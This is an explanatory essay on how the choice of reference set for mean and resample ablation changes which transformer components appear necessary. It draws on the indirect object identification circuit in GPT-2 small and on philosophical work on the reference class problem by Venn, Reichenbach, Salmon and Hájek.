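# The reference class problem for typical activations in mean and resample ablation

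## What ablation replaces, and why the replacement needs a reference set

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network contributes to its behaviour. A researcher runs the network, replaces one part's output with another value, and compares the result with that of a normal run. The change in performance shows how much the network relied on that part. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal computations.

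When researchers ablate part of a network, they often replace its output with a typical one, either its average output or its output on another input picked at random. But an output is typical only relative to some set of inputs, and any single input belongs to many sets. Philosophers of probability call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. In ablation experiments, the choice of set can change which parts of the network appear to matter.

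### Tokens, components and the residual stream

The networks here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks), each with a numbered position in the sequence. At each position, the model maintains a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream's starting value as a combination of one vector for the token and one for its position. The model's components then take the stream as input and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probability of each possible next token.

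The main components are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head carries information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted blend of their contents to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within one position at a time, and its inner units are called neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both roles with the Golden Gate Bridge. Attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in the stream at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the landmark.

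Because every component adds its output, the stream is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP layer in each layer up to $\ell$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The number or vector that a component outputs on a given input at a given position is its activation. Ablation exchanges one term of this sum for another. Every later component then computes from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes both the component's direct contribution to the output and whatever later components would have made of it.

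### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about reference sets comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small solves this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by present standards. The researchers created the prompts by filling in names, places and objects at random in 15 sentence templates. Every filler word was one token long, so that positions lined up between prompts from the same template.

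They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. A difference of $d$ means the model gives the correct name $e^d$ times the probability of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 35, and it ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. But the correct name received a probability of only 49% on average, with the rest spread over the wrong name and all other tokens. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to names in general.

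### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation experiment starts from an evaluation set, the prompts on which the researcher scores the model. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the score. The researcher then runs the same prompt again, but overwrites the chosen component's activation with a replacement value $v$, lets all later computation proceed normally, and scores the new output. The measured effect is the average drop in score between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a similar procedure for copying activations from one run into another.

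The common methods differ in where $v$ comes from. Two of them need a reference set $R$, a sample of inputs and positions on which the researcher has recorded the component's activation $a$.

| Method | What the researcher records first | What overwrites the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's activation on every member of $R$ | The average of those activations, $\frac{1}{\lvert R\rvert}\sum_{r \in R} a(r)$ |
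| Resample ablation | The component's activation on members of $R$ | The activation $a(r)$ on one member $r$, drawn at random |

In resample ablation the result depends on the draw, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of prompts and average the scores.

A transformer has "no null value" for a component's output, as Oskin (2026) puts it in *Through the Looking Glass*, and dropping the output from the sum is the same as setting it to zero. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons against doing that. Zero is an arbitrary value that doesn't inherently mean "no information", and later components may rely on a component's average activation as a bias, a constant offset in their own calculations, which zero removes. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. Li, Davies and Nadeau argued in *Circuit Breaking* (2023) that zero can even act as a signal where the component rarely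 outputs anything near it, whereas the mean is the most general estimate of a withheld value.

The mean may be a value that the component never outputs on any real input. A resampled value $a(r)$ always did occur, but it carries information specific to another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or combines signals that never occurred together in training. They call this second effect spoofing.

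To measure the spoofing effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to GPT-2 small's performance on IOI. For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. It carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so on this task most of the importance that the usual methods assign to a component comes from the value inserted rather than from the information removed. Mean ablation does best of the three, but the inserted value still accounts for two thirds of its measured damage for the median component.

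### Necessary components and sufficient circuits

Overwriting one component and leaving the rest of the model alone tests whether that component is necessary. A necessary component, in the sense used from here on, is one whose ablation lowers performance by more than a stated threshold. Barez and colleagues express the loss as a fraction,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score with the component ablated}}{\text{average score of the full model}},$$

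so that an ablation which cut GPT-2 small's logit difference from 3.56 to 1.78 would give a necessity of one half. The same formula applies when a researcher ablates several components together. Large groups call for a control, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each group with a random group of the same size and the same mix of component types.

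The converse experiment overwrites everything except a chosen subset and asks whether the subset is sufficient. Such a subset, together with the connections between its members, is a circuit if it carries out the behaviour in question. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside it is ablated. For the logit difference, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as

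$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

Wang and colleagues proposed an IOI circuit of 26 attention heads, each active at particular token positions, which together make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When they mean-ablated the other heads, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. They left the MLP layers untouched, so this result doesn't show whether the 26 heads could do the task without the MLPs.

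Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the output requires both component A and component B. Ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient. In the second, either component is sufficient, so ablating one changes nothing because the other is still there. GPT-2 small contains something close to the second circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing in the unablated run.

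The choice of replacement value affects tests of sufficiency far more than tests of necessity. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each of a set of predictions. In the necessity test, ablating those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. In the sufficiency test, keeping only those components and ablating all the others preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin attributes the higher figure for zeros to the fact that most of what the other components add to the residual stream counts against the predicted token, and zeros remove that too. These percentages come from one small model, but the imbalance is unsurprising because a test of sufficiency replaces nearly the whole network, so most of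 what reaches the output is replacement material.

### The choice of reference set

Definitions of ablation tend to leave the source of the replacement open. Wang and colleagues define mean ablation as using the average "across some reference distribution", and the necessity score of Barez and colleagues, four years later, has activations replaced with "some reference values". What fills the gap matters because of what an average retains. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation into its mean over the reference set and its deviation from that mean:

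$$a(x) = \mu_R + \delta_R(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both an activation's mean over the reference set $R$ and its deviation from that mean. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so whatever is constant across $R$ stays in the model. Resample ablation also keeps what all members of $R$ have in common, as Miller and colleagues note.

Suppose an attention head outputs a name at the end of an IOI prompt. If every prompt in the reference set also calls for a name at that point, the head's average output still carries the information that a name comes next, and the ablation removes only the information about which name. If the reference set consists of recipes, news reports and computer code, the average carries little or none of either kind of information, and the ablation removes both. The two experiments therefore test different things, even though the component and the prompt are the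 same. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that "the ablation partly determines the task".

Nothing about the prompt itself settles which set to use. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a piece of English, an IOI prompt, a text with a name at its second position and an instance of a particular sentence frame. Each of these descriptions is a possible reference class, a rule for which inputs and positions count as comparable, and each has its own average. Researchers have drawn their reference sets from four main candidates:

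- General text: the average runs over a broad sample of the data on which the model trained, as in the work of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, whose models trained on Python code.
- Task data: the average runs over prompts for the task under study, or over a variant of them that removes the answer.
- Same position: each token position has its own average, so that the replacement at the tenth token comes only from tenth tokens.
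- Same template: the average runs only over prompts built on the same sentence frame, so that a given position has the same grammatical role in all of them.

For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged activations separately at each position within each template, over sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original ones. Zero ablation needs no reference set, but its replacement value is arbitrary, and the researcher has to accept any disturbance it causes. Anyone who uses a mean or a resampled value has to decide which inputs and positions count as comparable, and then consider how much a finding that some component is necessary depends on that choice.

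## The reference class problem in probability and in claims about causes

Anyone who estimates a chance from past records has to decide which records are comparable, and different choices can give very different estimates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem in the twentieth century, but the English logician John Venn had already analyzed it in the nineteenth. A similar problem arises for claims about causes, which are closer to what an ablation experiment measures.

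### Venn's consumptive Englishman

Venn imagined a man called John Smith and asked how likely he is to survive another year. Suppose 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. If John Smith is 30, lives in India and has cancer, all three figures apply to him.

Statistical statements can all be true and still support different expectations about the same person. This can't happen with statements that hold for every member of a class. If every man of 30 lived to 50 and nobody with cancer did, no man of 30 could have cancer, and meeting one who did would prove one of the statements false.

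The conflict is mild when one class lies inside another, because the narrower class is the obvious choice if it has enough members for a stable average. John Smith is a man, a mammal and an animal, but survival rates for all animals are a poor guide to his chances because most animals have so little in common with him.

Classes that overlap cause more trouble when neither contains the other, because there is no narrower one to prefer. Venn supposed that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). He admitted that he had invented the figures, but they are compatible. A consumptive Englishman can't use them to decide whether to go, because the two rates don't determine the rate among people who belong to both classes. The table gives two populations that fit Venn's figures. Each has 1,000 English people and 1,000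 consumptives, with 50 people who are both, and anyone whom the stay doesn't harm counts as benefiting.

| Number who benefit | English only (950 people) | English and consumptive (50 people) | Consumptive only (950 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| Population B | 100 | 0 | 900 |

In both populations, 100 of the 1,000 English people and 900 of the 1,000 consumptives benefit from the stay. But it benefits every consumptive English person in population A and none in population B. If the overlap between the two classes were larger, the populations could differ less. For example, if 200 people belonged to both classes, exactly half of them would have to benefit, because only 100 English people benefit and only 100 consumptives are harmed.

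Venn answered that the two averages do not contradict each other, because they describe groups and not John Smith. An insurance office could charge him either the English rate or the consumptive rate and still balance its books in the long run, but only while the mix of customers stayed the same. Once consumptive English people noticed that the consumptive rate was lower, they would all register as consumptives. If their own prospects lay between the two rates, the English class would lose its healthiest members and the consumptive class would gain its least healthy ones. Both averages would get worse although nobody's health had changed. The average for a mixed class therefore depends on the proportions of its members as well as on how the class is described.

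### Reichenbach's rule and the class of one

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Paul Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* (2012) splits this rule into two principles. First, if an individual $c$ belongs to a class $R$, and a fraction $r$ of the members of $R$ have some property $T$, that is a reason to assign probability $r$ to $c$ having $T$. Second, that reason no longer holds if $c$ also belongs to a narrower class inside $R$ where the fraction is known to be different. Suppose 5% of dogs have fleas and the neighbour's dog, Flint, is a dachshund. Then 5% is a reasonable estimate for Flint until someone finds out that the rate for dachshunds is different.

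The preference for narrow classes has a mathematical justification. Suppose a forecaster has to assign the same probability $p$ to every member of a class in which a fraction $r$ have the property. The average squared error of the forecasts is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = r$. Now suppose that the class consists of two halves with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who ignores the division does best with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, for an average error of 0.25. Someone who uses the rate in each half has an average error of only 0.09. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (2017), proved a general version of this result. Among policies that treat indistinguishable cases alike, using the rate in the most specific class gives the best total score under every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which forecasters expect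 to do best by reporting what they actually believe.

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true rate in each class. A forecaster who has met only three consumptive Englishmen does not know the rate for consumptive Englishmen, so Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics as well as a narrow class. These requirements conflict, because each added detail about John Smith makes the class more like him but also smaller.

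If we keep adding details, the class eventually contains only John Smith. The rate in that class is either 0 or 1, and nobody can know which until the year is over, so the narrowest class gives no help. Every individual has a class of one, which is narrower than any other. If narrower classes always took precedence, it would override all the useful ones.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with this by letting a narrower class override a broader one only when what is known about the narrower class's rate conflicts with the broader rate. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, and the rate among southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%. Since 25% is within that range, it remains the best estimate for a southern Californian. Similarly, a class of one doesn't override a broader class if we know only that its rate is between 0 and 1, because that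 range includes every possible rate.

Thorn found cases where Kyburg's test is too lenient. Suppose that 51% of the balls in a company's urns are red, and that one ball comes from an urn of 100 balls, of which 49 are known to be white. Anywhere from 0 to 51 of the balls in that urn could be red. Kyburg's test still allows a 51% probability that the ball is red, because 51% lies within the possible range. Under Thorn's alternative, the estimate is rejected if the forecaster knows something about the narrower class that wouldn't hold for an arbitrary subset of the same size. The 51% estimate therefore fails, because the forecaster knows that the urn contains at least 49 white balls.

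A class can also be narrow for a bad reason. For example, Flint belongs to the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. Almost none of its members lived to twelve, but this is no evidence about how long Flint will live, because the other members were chosen by the age at which they died. Any version of the rule must restrict how people may construct classes.

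### Salmon's rule and relevant properties

Instead of making the class as narrow as the data allow, Wesley Salmon proposed the broadest class that is homogeneous. The proposal belongs to a theory of explanation that Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, based on statistical relevance. On this view, explaining an event means identifying the factors that change its probability, even if the event remains improbable. A property $C$ is relevant to an outcome $B$ within a class $A$ if

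$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

A class is homogeneous if no relevant property divides it further. In explaining Salmon's idea, Cosma Shalizi notes that taking birth control pills is irrelevant to men failing to get pregnant. The class of men and the class of men who take the pill are both homogeneous for this outcome and have the same probability, but using the narrower class wrongly suggests that the pill matters. Salmon's rule avoids this by choosing the broadest homogeneous class. The pill does change the probability among women, so a property can be relevant in one class and irrelevant in another.

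Salmon admitted only properties that determine a place selection, a way of picking members of a class without using information about whether they have the outcome. Without this restriction, we could divide any class perfectly by the outcome itself. His rule lets us divide Englishmen by whether they are consumptive, but not by whether they will benefit from Madeira.

Even with this restriction, there may be few homogeneous classes to choose from. Lehman (1972), in a paper also called *Statistical Explanation*, argued that scientific explanations cannot in general satisfy the requirement. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, reports that the philosopher J. Alberto Coffa went further and denied that objectively homogeneous classes exist, apart from trivial ones. In a deterministic world, a full enough description of each traveller would settle who will benefit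 from Madeira, so some property would divide every class in which a few benefit and others don't. Only classes with a uniform outcome would remain, and their rates would be 0 or 1, the same as for a class of one. This argument may not apply to genuinely random events such as radioactive decay, but most of medicine and insurance doesn't deal with those.

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that statistical explanation was relative to what people know at the time. On that view, a class may count as homogeneous if nobody knows of a relevant way to divide it. Salmon wanted an objective notion of homogeneity instead, and Hanna writes in *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* that one purpose of Salmon's later definition was to refute Hempel's view. I find it hard to see how anyone with finite data could apply the objective notion directly.

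In practice, people can test only the properties that someone has recorded, so a class that looks homogeneous may turn out to be mixed once someone measures a new one.

### Hájek's argument that every useful account has the problem

Venn and Reichenbach both took probabilities to be frequencies, so the problem might seem to be a defect of that view. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main alternatives have versions of it too:

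- The classical account defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it needs a list of cases. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if equal ranges of length are equally possible, but 1/8 if equal ranges of volume are.
- The logical account takes probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. "John Smith is English" and "John Smith is consumptive" support different conclusions about Madeira, so someone has to decide what goes into the evidence.
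- The propensity account takes probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. The same coin toss is a toss of a coin, a toss by a particular machine and a toss at a particular speed, and the tendency may differ between these set-ups.
- The subjectivist account takes probability to be a person's degree of belief. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, the person must choose which frequencies to match.

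A subjectivist can avoid choosing a reference class by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then almost any degree of belief about John Smith is acceptable, and the account no longer explains why anyone should rely on probabilities. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should bear on it.

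Hájek separates two easily confused questions, the metaphysical question of what John Smith's probability of benefiting really is and the epistemological question of which probability Smith should act on.

His answer to the metaphysical question is that there is no such thing as the probability of benefiting on its own. There is a probability of 0.1 given that a person is English and a probability of 0.9 given that a person is consumptive, and these no more contradict each other than a town's being north of one city and south of another. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind as a ratio,

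$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as the ratio $P(A \cap B)/P(B)$. One reason is that the ratio is undefined when $P(B)$ is zero, even where the conditional probability is clear. For example, a point picked at random on the Earth's surface has zero probability of lying exactly on the equator, but given that it does, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is one half.

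Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological question open. John Smith can accept both conditional probabilities and still not know whether to go to Madeira.

### Two replies

Thorn thinks that sceptics give up too early. Thorn writes that people who argue the problem is fatal typically only describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version of it. Thorn claims that, given what someone knows, good rules usually determine which probability to use, but doesn't claim that John Smith has a probability independent of all information.

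Cross-cutting classes are the hardest test of that claim. Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion until someone collects data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), instead constructs a new class out of the two old ones. It contains every pair of people, one from each class, who share the same outcome. John Smith paired with himself is such a pair, because he belongs to both classes. If the rates in the two classes are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the share of these pairs in which both people have the property is

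$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

Venn's rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Thorn considers such an answer almost beyond doubt when two equally strong pieces of evidence point in opposite directions.

The formula is less convincing when the two rates agree. Suppose that Madeira benefits nine out of ten people of every kind. Being English or consumptive then makes no difference, but the formula turns two rates of 0.9 into a probability of about 0.99 because it counts the same general tendency twice. The answer of one half may be a sensible degree of belief for someone who knows nothing else, but it isn't an estimate of how consumptive English people fare. In both populations in the table, any answer further from the truth would favour the wrong side.

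Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert replied differently in 2025. They accept that the problem has no general solution for a single person, but argue that it shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose that two hospital models predict each patient's chance of readmission, and that both match the actual rates in every group anyone has checked. Their predictions could still differ for many patients. Roth and Tolbert's method forms one group of patients for whom the first model's prediction is clearly higher, and another for whom the second model's is clearly higher. At least one of these groups must be large if the predictions often differ.

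Suppose the first model predicts an average readmission rate of 70% in that group and the second predicts 30%. Whatever the actual rate is, at least one model must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more. The hospital can look up the rate, correct the model that missed it and repeat the process. Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must stop eventually, and when it does the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two fairly accurate models would need roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients.

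Both models may still be wrong about a particular patient, and the method does not identify the right class for that patient. It also requires that both models predict the same outcome and that someone can eventually observe that outcome.

### Typical of whom

Causal claims often rely on a comparison with what is normal. People call the faulty brake the cause of a crash, rather than the road, because brakes usually work. But what is normal also depends on the reference class.

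In 2012 the philosophers Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose distinguished two kinds of typicality in such judgments. In a story that experimenters often use, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later needs a pen but has none. If this professor takes pens every week but other professors hardly ever do, taking a pen is typical for the agent but atypical for the population.

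Earlier work had suggested that people tend to see unusual behaviour as the cause of what follows. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose found that people's judgments depended little on whether the behaviour was typical of the population. Contrary to the earlier suggestion, people were more inclined to call someone a cause for doing what that person usually does. These experiments concern how people use the word "cause", not causation itself. They show that the claim "typical behaviour affects causal judgments" is too vague to test without a specified reference class.

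A well-known definition of health has the same gap. In 1977 the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined health in terms of normal function, and normal function as the contribution that a part of the body typically makes to survival and reproduction. By "typically" he meant among organisms of the same species, sex and age group. A bone density normal at 80 may therefore count as a deficiency at 30.

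Elselijn Kingma objected in 2007 that Boorse had not justified this choice of classes. Statistics alone don't rule out using heavy drinkers as a reference class, and a damaged liver might be typical in that class and so count as healthy. Boorse can answer that age and sex mark real differences in how bodies are designed to work, whereas heavy drinking doesn't. But deciding which differences belong to the design and which are defects is close to deciding what is healthy, which the definition was supposed to do. Both sides can accept that a liver is typical of heavy drinkers and atypical of adults in general. They disagree about which comparison should determine whether it is healthy.

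### What makes a difference

In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin made a related point about measuring causes. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can count the bricks to find how much each person built. If one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much each contributed, because the wall needs both. Genes and environment are more like the second pair, so it makes no sense to say that so many centimetres of someone's height came from genes and the rest from food.

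What researchers can do is ask how much of the variation in height between people goes with variation in their genes. In the simplest case, where the two influences are independent and add up, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{trait}) = \text{Var}(\text{genetic part}) + \text{Var}(\text{environmental part}).$$

Both parts depend on the population. If everyone ate the same food, differences in food would explain none of the variation in height, though people would still need food to grow. Lewontin concluded that such an analysis applies only to the particular mix of genes and environments in the population studied, so it doesn't measure how much each cause matters in general.

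The number of legs is an extreme example. Human legs develop under the control of genes, and without those genes nobody would have any. But most people who have fewer than two legs lost one through accident or illness. Take an invented population in which one person in 1,000 has lost a leg in an accident and one in 100,000 was born without one because of a genetic variant. Write the number of legs as

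$$L = 2 - A - B,$$

where $A$ is 1 for someone who lost a leg in an accident and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the same for the genetic variant. A quantity that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. If $A$ and $B$ are independent, the variance from accidents is about 0.001 and the variance from genes about 0.00001. Genes account for about 1% of the variation in how many legs people have.

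In a clinic for this hereditary condition, half the patients have the variant. The accident rate is still one in 1,000, but the variance from genes is now 0.25, and genes account for more than 99% of the variation. Genes build legs the same way in both groups, which differ only in their mix of people.

In 2007 the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters distinguished potential difference makers from actual ones. A potential difference maker is something that would change the outcome if someone changed it. An actual difference maker also varies within a given population, and its variation accounts for at least some of the actual variation in the outcome. Genes for limb development are potential difference makers in every population, but they account for almost none of the actual differences in the general population and nearly all of them in the clinic. Waters's distinction makes causal importance relative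 to a population, but once someone names the population, what varies in it and what effect that variation has are matters of fact.

An experiment that swapped genes would show the same contrast. If each person in the general population had developed with the limb genes of another member picked at random, about 20 people in a million would have been born with a different number of legs, because ten would have lost the variant and ten would have acquired it. Removing the genes would have left everyone without legs. Drawing the replacements from vertebrates in general, including fish and snakes, would have had a far larger effect than drawing them from other people. All of these results would be correct, so anyone asking whether limb genes matter would have to say which kind of change they meant.

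### What carries over to ablation

Resample ablation resembles the gene swap, and zero ablation resembles the removal. Resampling keeps whatever the members of a reference set share, so it misses a component that does the same essential thing on all of them, even though that component is a potential difference maker. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a reference class, just as a claim about John Smith's chances is on Hájek's view. Two researchers who use the same model, prompts, score and reference set should still get the same answer, apart from sampling error, so the result isn't subjective.

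Reference classes for activations also overlap without one containing the other. The name "John" at the tenth position of an IOI prompt belongs both to the class of tenth tokens in sentences built on the same template and to the class of occurrences of "John" in any text. Venn's difficulty was that nobody had statistics for consumptive Englishmen. Researchers who study language models can usually get data on the overlap, because they can write as many sentences as they like with "John" in that position. But more data may not help them, since holding both the template and the name fixed changes what the ablation removes.

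A reference class of one is useless in ablation too, but for a different reason than in Venn's case, where the rate is unknown until the outcome is known. If the reference set contains only the prompt under test, at the same position, mean ablation and resample ablation both replace the activation with itself. The run doesn't change, so the measured effect is known in advance to be zero, and every component appears unnecessary.

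The arguments for choosing one class over another apply less well to ablation, because ablation doesn't estimate a probability. Thorn's proof favours narrow classes because their forecasts are closer to what happens. An ablation measures the effect of a change the researcher makes, and no later outcome could show that one replacement is more accurate than another. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.2 with one reference set and by 1.5 with another. These are the effects of two different interventions, and both can be right, whereas two forecasts of the same patient's readmission are competing estimates of a single quantity. The procedure that Roth and Tolbert describe would have nothing to check the two effects against.

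In ablation, the prompt under test doesn't have to belong to the reference class. John Smith belongs to every class used to predict his future, but no IOI prompt belongs to the class of three-name sentences from which Wang and colleagues took their averages. They chose that class because its sentences lack the information the task depends on, so it is useful for comparison because of how it differs from the IOI prompts as well as what it shares with them.

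## How the reference set enters the measured effect

A reference set affects an ablation experiment only through the replacement values researchers take from it. If the model's score depends on the activation in a simple enough way, we can calculate how the measured effect changes between reference sets. The same calculation shows when using the set's average gives a different result from drawing single values from it.

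### The effect of a mean and of a draw

Let $f(x, v)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$ when a component's activation has the value $v$. In a normal run the component outputs $a(x)$, so the score is $f(x, a(x))$. If $\mu_R$ is the average activation over the reference set $R$, mean ablation lowers the score by

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}}(x) = f(x, a(x)) - f(x, \mu_R).$$

Resample ablation, averaged over every possible draw, lowers it by

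$$\Delta_{\text{resample}}(x) = f(x, a(x)) - \frac{1}{\lvert R\rvert}\sum_{r \in R} f(x, a(r)).$$

A negative value means that the ablation raised the score. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, points out that mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once with the result. Resample ablation instead runs the model with each activation separately and averages the effects.

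### Scores that are linear in the activation

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the component's outputs plus a contribution from the rest of the model, $f(x, v) = w \cdot v + b(x)$. Then it makes no difference whether we average before or after running the model, and both formulas reduce to

$$\Delta(x) = w \cdot (a(x) - \mu_R).$$

Switching the reference set from $R$ to $S$ changes the effect by $w \cdot (\mu_R - \mu_S)$, the same amount for every prompt. The switch can therefore make a component count as necessary when it didn't before, but it can't change which prompts depend on the component most.

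The average effect over an evaluation set $E$ is $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_R)$. If the researcher also uses $E$ as the reference set $R$, this average is zero, so every component appears to have no effect on average, however much its output varies.

For example, suppose the score on every prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and each name is correct on half of the prompts. A component adds 1 to this score when Mary is correct and subtracts 1 when John is. Its average contribution is 0, so mean ablation lowers the score by 1 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1 on the others. The average effect is zero, even though the component carries exactly the information the task requires.

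The logit difference used for IOI avoids this cancellation because it subtracts the wrong name's logit from the correct name's. The weights therefore change with the correct name. In the example, $w$ is 1 when Mary is correct and −1 when John is, so the component adds 1 to the score on every prompt and ablating it costs 1 on every prompt. With weights $w(x)$ that depend on the prompt, the average effect becomes

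$$\overline{w(x) \cdot a(x)} - \overline{w(x)} \cdot \mu_R,$$

where the bars stand for averages over the evaluation set. When $R = E$, this is the covariance between the weights and the activation, summed over the activation's coordinates. It is large if the component's output changes along with the correct answer, and zero if the output is always the same.

If researchers assign the names in IOI prompts at random, each name is correct as often as it is wrong, so the average of $w(x)$ is zero and the term containing $\mu_R$ disappears from the formula. In a linear model, every constant replacement would then give the same average drop in logit difference, whether it came from IOI prompts, general text or a vector of zeros. Real models give different averages, which must come from the nonlinear steps after the ablated component, names that are not perfectly balanced, or replacements that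 vary with the prompt. A score that compares the correct name with all other tokens still depends on $\mu_R$, because its weights always favour names over other words and so don't average to zero.

### A worked example with three components

Suppose a researcher scores a model by its margin, here the logit of the correct name minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. In this invented example, three components add up to a margin of 6 at the end of one task prompt. A format component contributes 2 because the next word should be a name. A position component contributes 1 at this token position, regardless of the text. A name component contributes 3 by identifying the correct name.

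Ablating a component lowers the margin by the component's contribution on this prompt minus its average contribution over the reference set. The researcher counts a component as necessary if the margin drops by more than 0.5.

| Reference class | Average format, position, name | Drop for format, position, name | Necessary components |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.8, 1, 3 | All three |
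| General text at the same position | 0.2, 1, 0 | 1.8, 0, 3 | Format and name |
| Task prompts of all templates | 2, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.6, 3 | Position and name |
| Same template with random names | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | Name |
| The prompt itself | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | None |

In general text the next token is seldom a name, so the format component averages only 0.2 there. Templates differ in length, so task prompts end at different positions, and the position component averages 0.4 at their last tokens. The name component supports different names on different prompts, so its contributions to any particular name average 0. The model and the prompt are the same in every row.

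The class of general text at the same position and the class of task prompts from all templates overlap, but neither contains the other. A news report has a token at the right position but isn't a task prompt, and a longer task prompt ends at the wrong position. A preference for narrower classes therefore doesn't settle which to use, and the two give different results for both the format and the position component. The class with the same template and random names lies inside both, but using it makes format and position both unnecessary, so it isn't a compromise between their results.

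The list also depends on the threshold. With task prompts from all templates, the position component passes the threshold by only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.7 would have left only the name component on the list.

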